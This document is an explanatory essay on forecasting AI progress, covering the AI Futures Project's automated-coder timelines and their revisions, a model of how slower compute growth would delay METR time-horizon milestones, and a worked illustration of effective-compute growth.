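The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts research as well as compute. In its model, software progress comes from research effort, which combines people, AI labor and compute for experiments. More capable AI does more of the coding and later helps choose experiments, so research effort grows even without new hires. Better software in turn makes the AI more capable. Whether this feedback accelerates depends on the returns to research and on how much a shortage of chips slows experiments.

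The main milestone is the "automated coder". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. As in Cotra's model, AI reaches the milestone at a certain level of effective compute, but the group estimates that level from METR's time horizon instead of the brain. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 100-fold error in the estimate moves the date by less than two years. Feedback from automation would reduce the error in the date, and slower growth would increase it.

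The group checks its forecasts against new evidence about every quarter. In the three months between the model's release and the first update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In that update, the group estimated that METR's horizon had recently been doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again and adds two other ways to set the required effective compute, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

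Some of the group's revisions follow corrections to its own model rather than new events. One forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* timelines had a median for human-level AI of 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, then moved it to 2033 in July 2025 after such corrections. Even the revisions based on time horizons can't show whether the research side of the model is right, because more compute and better research both lengthen the horizon. A better test would compare the model's predicted research effort and software efficiency with a company's internal records.

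### If compute growth slows

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a forecast from the assumption that compute drives both training and research. They write the time horizon Y as

Y = F(AC)

where A is software efficiency, C is training compute and F is an unknown function. Software progress follows the idea production function, with experiment compute as the only research input. In the long run, software efficiency then grows at r times the rate of experiment compute, where r is the returns to research. If experiment and training compute both grow at the rate g, and F is a power law with exponent γ, then

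growth of Y = γ(1 + r)g

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If r is 0.95, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows 3.8-fold a year, but only about every 23 months when it grows 1.5-fold.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections for future compute, as reported by The Information, which imply slower growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they reach it seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining doublings happen after the slowdown begins.

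Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, assuming that models within a family differ mainly in compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 percent after they corrected for how each developer split compute between model size and text. The evidence is thin because it covers only two families and because they inferred many of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The larger models also gained somewhat less than a straight line predicts. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

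Adding human researchers to the model made less difference. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. (The calculation gives labor the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill had given to compute. Correcting this would bring the result closer to 50.)

The forecast isn't evidence that compute drives research, because the model assumes that it does. The model also rules out the case in which AI labor speeds up software progress with a fixed stock of chips. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), takes a middle position, predicting that limits on compute will slow the trend somewhat and that more investment in algorithms will partly offset this.

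Recent progress has also overtaken the baseline. A one-month horizon is about 166 working hours, or 3.8 doublings from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AI would reach it around May 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. Either way, AI could reach this milestone before most of the slowdown, which would mainly delay longer horizons and higher reliability. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends a doubling time of 170 days to a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability, four years away, but doubts the result, partly because compute growth will probably slow around then.

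### An illustration

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives similar rates of 4.5-fold and threefold. Now suppose compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year.

If software progress doesn't depend on compute, it continues at threefold, and effective compute grows 1.5 × 3, or 4.5-fold. But suppose that 88 percent of its logarithmic growth comes from scale-dependent innovations, the share Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. That part slows in proportion to the logarithmic growth of compute:

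software progress = 3^(0.12 + 0.88 × ln 1.5/ln 4) ≈ 1.5

Effective compute then grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or about 2.3. The last row of the table shows the result if all software progress slows in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

| Assumption | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12-fold | 2.8 |
| Software independent of compute | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
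| 88 percent dependent on scale | 2.3-fold | 8.4 |
| Fully dependent on compute | 2.1-fold | 9.5 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 88 percent figure comes from a comparison with networks from 2012 and might be much lower for recent improvements in data and post-training.

Before the slowdown, all these assumptions predict the same twelvefold growth, so data from those years can't show which one is right. After it, assuming a gain of 9.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every tenfold increase in effective compute, scores would rise by 6 points a year if software progress were independent of scale and by 3.3 if it were 88 percent dependent. After two years the difference would be more than 5 points.

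The period between GPT-4 and GPT-5 partially tested whether research progress depends on growth in compute. Scores kept rising while training compute for the record-setting models grew slowly, which is some evidence that it does not. However, OpenAI's total compute, including what it used for experiments, did not slow in the same way.

A more informative case would be a company that stops enlarging its training runs but keeps adding chips for experiments. If its software progress then slowed, that would suggest the gains depended on larger training runs. If progress slowed only when experiment compute also stopped growing, a shortage of experiments would be the more likely cause. A fall in investment would probably reduce training runs, experiments and hiring together, so outsiders would need separate figures for each.
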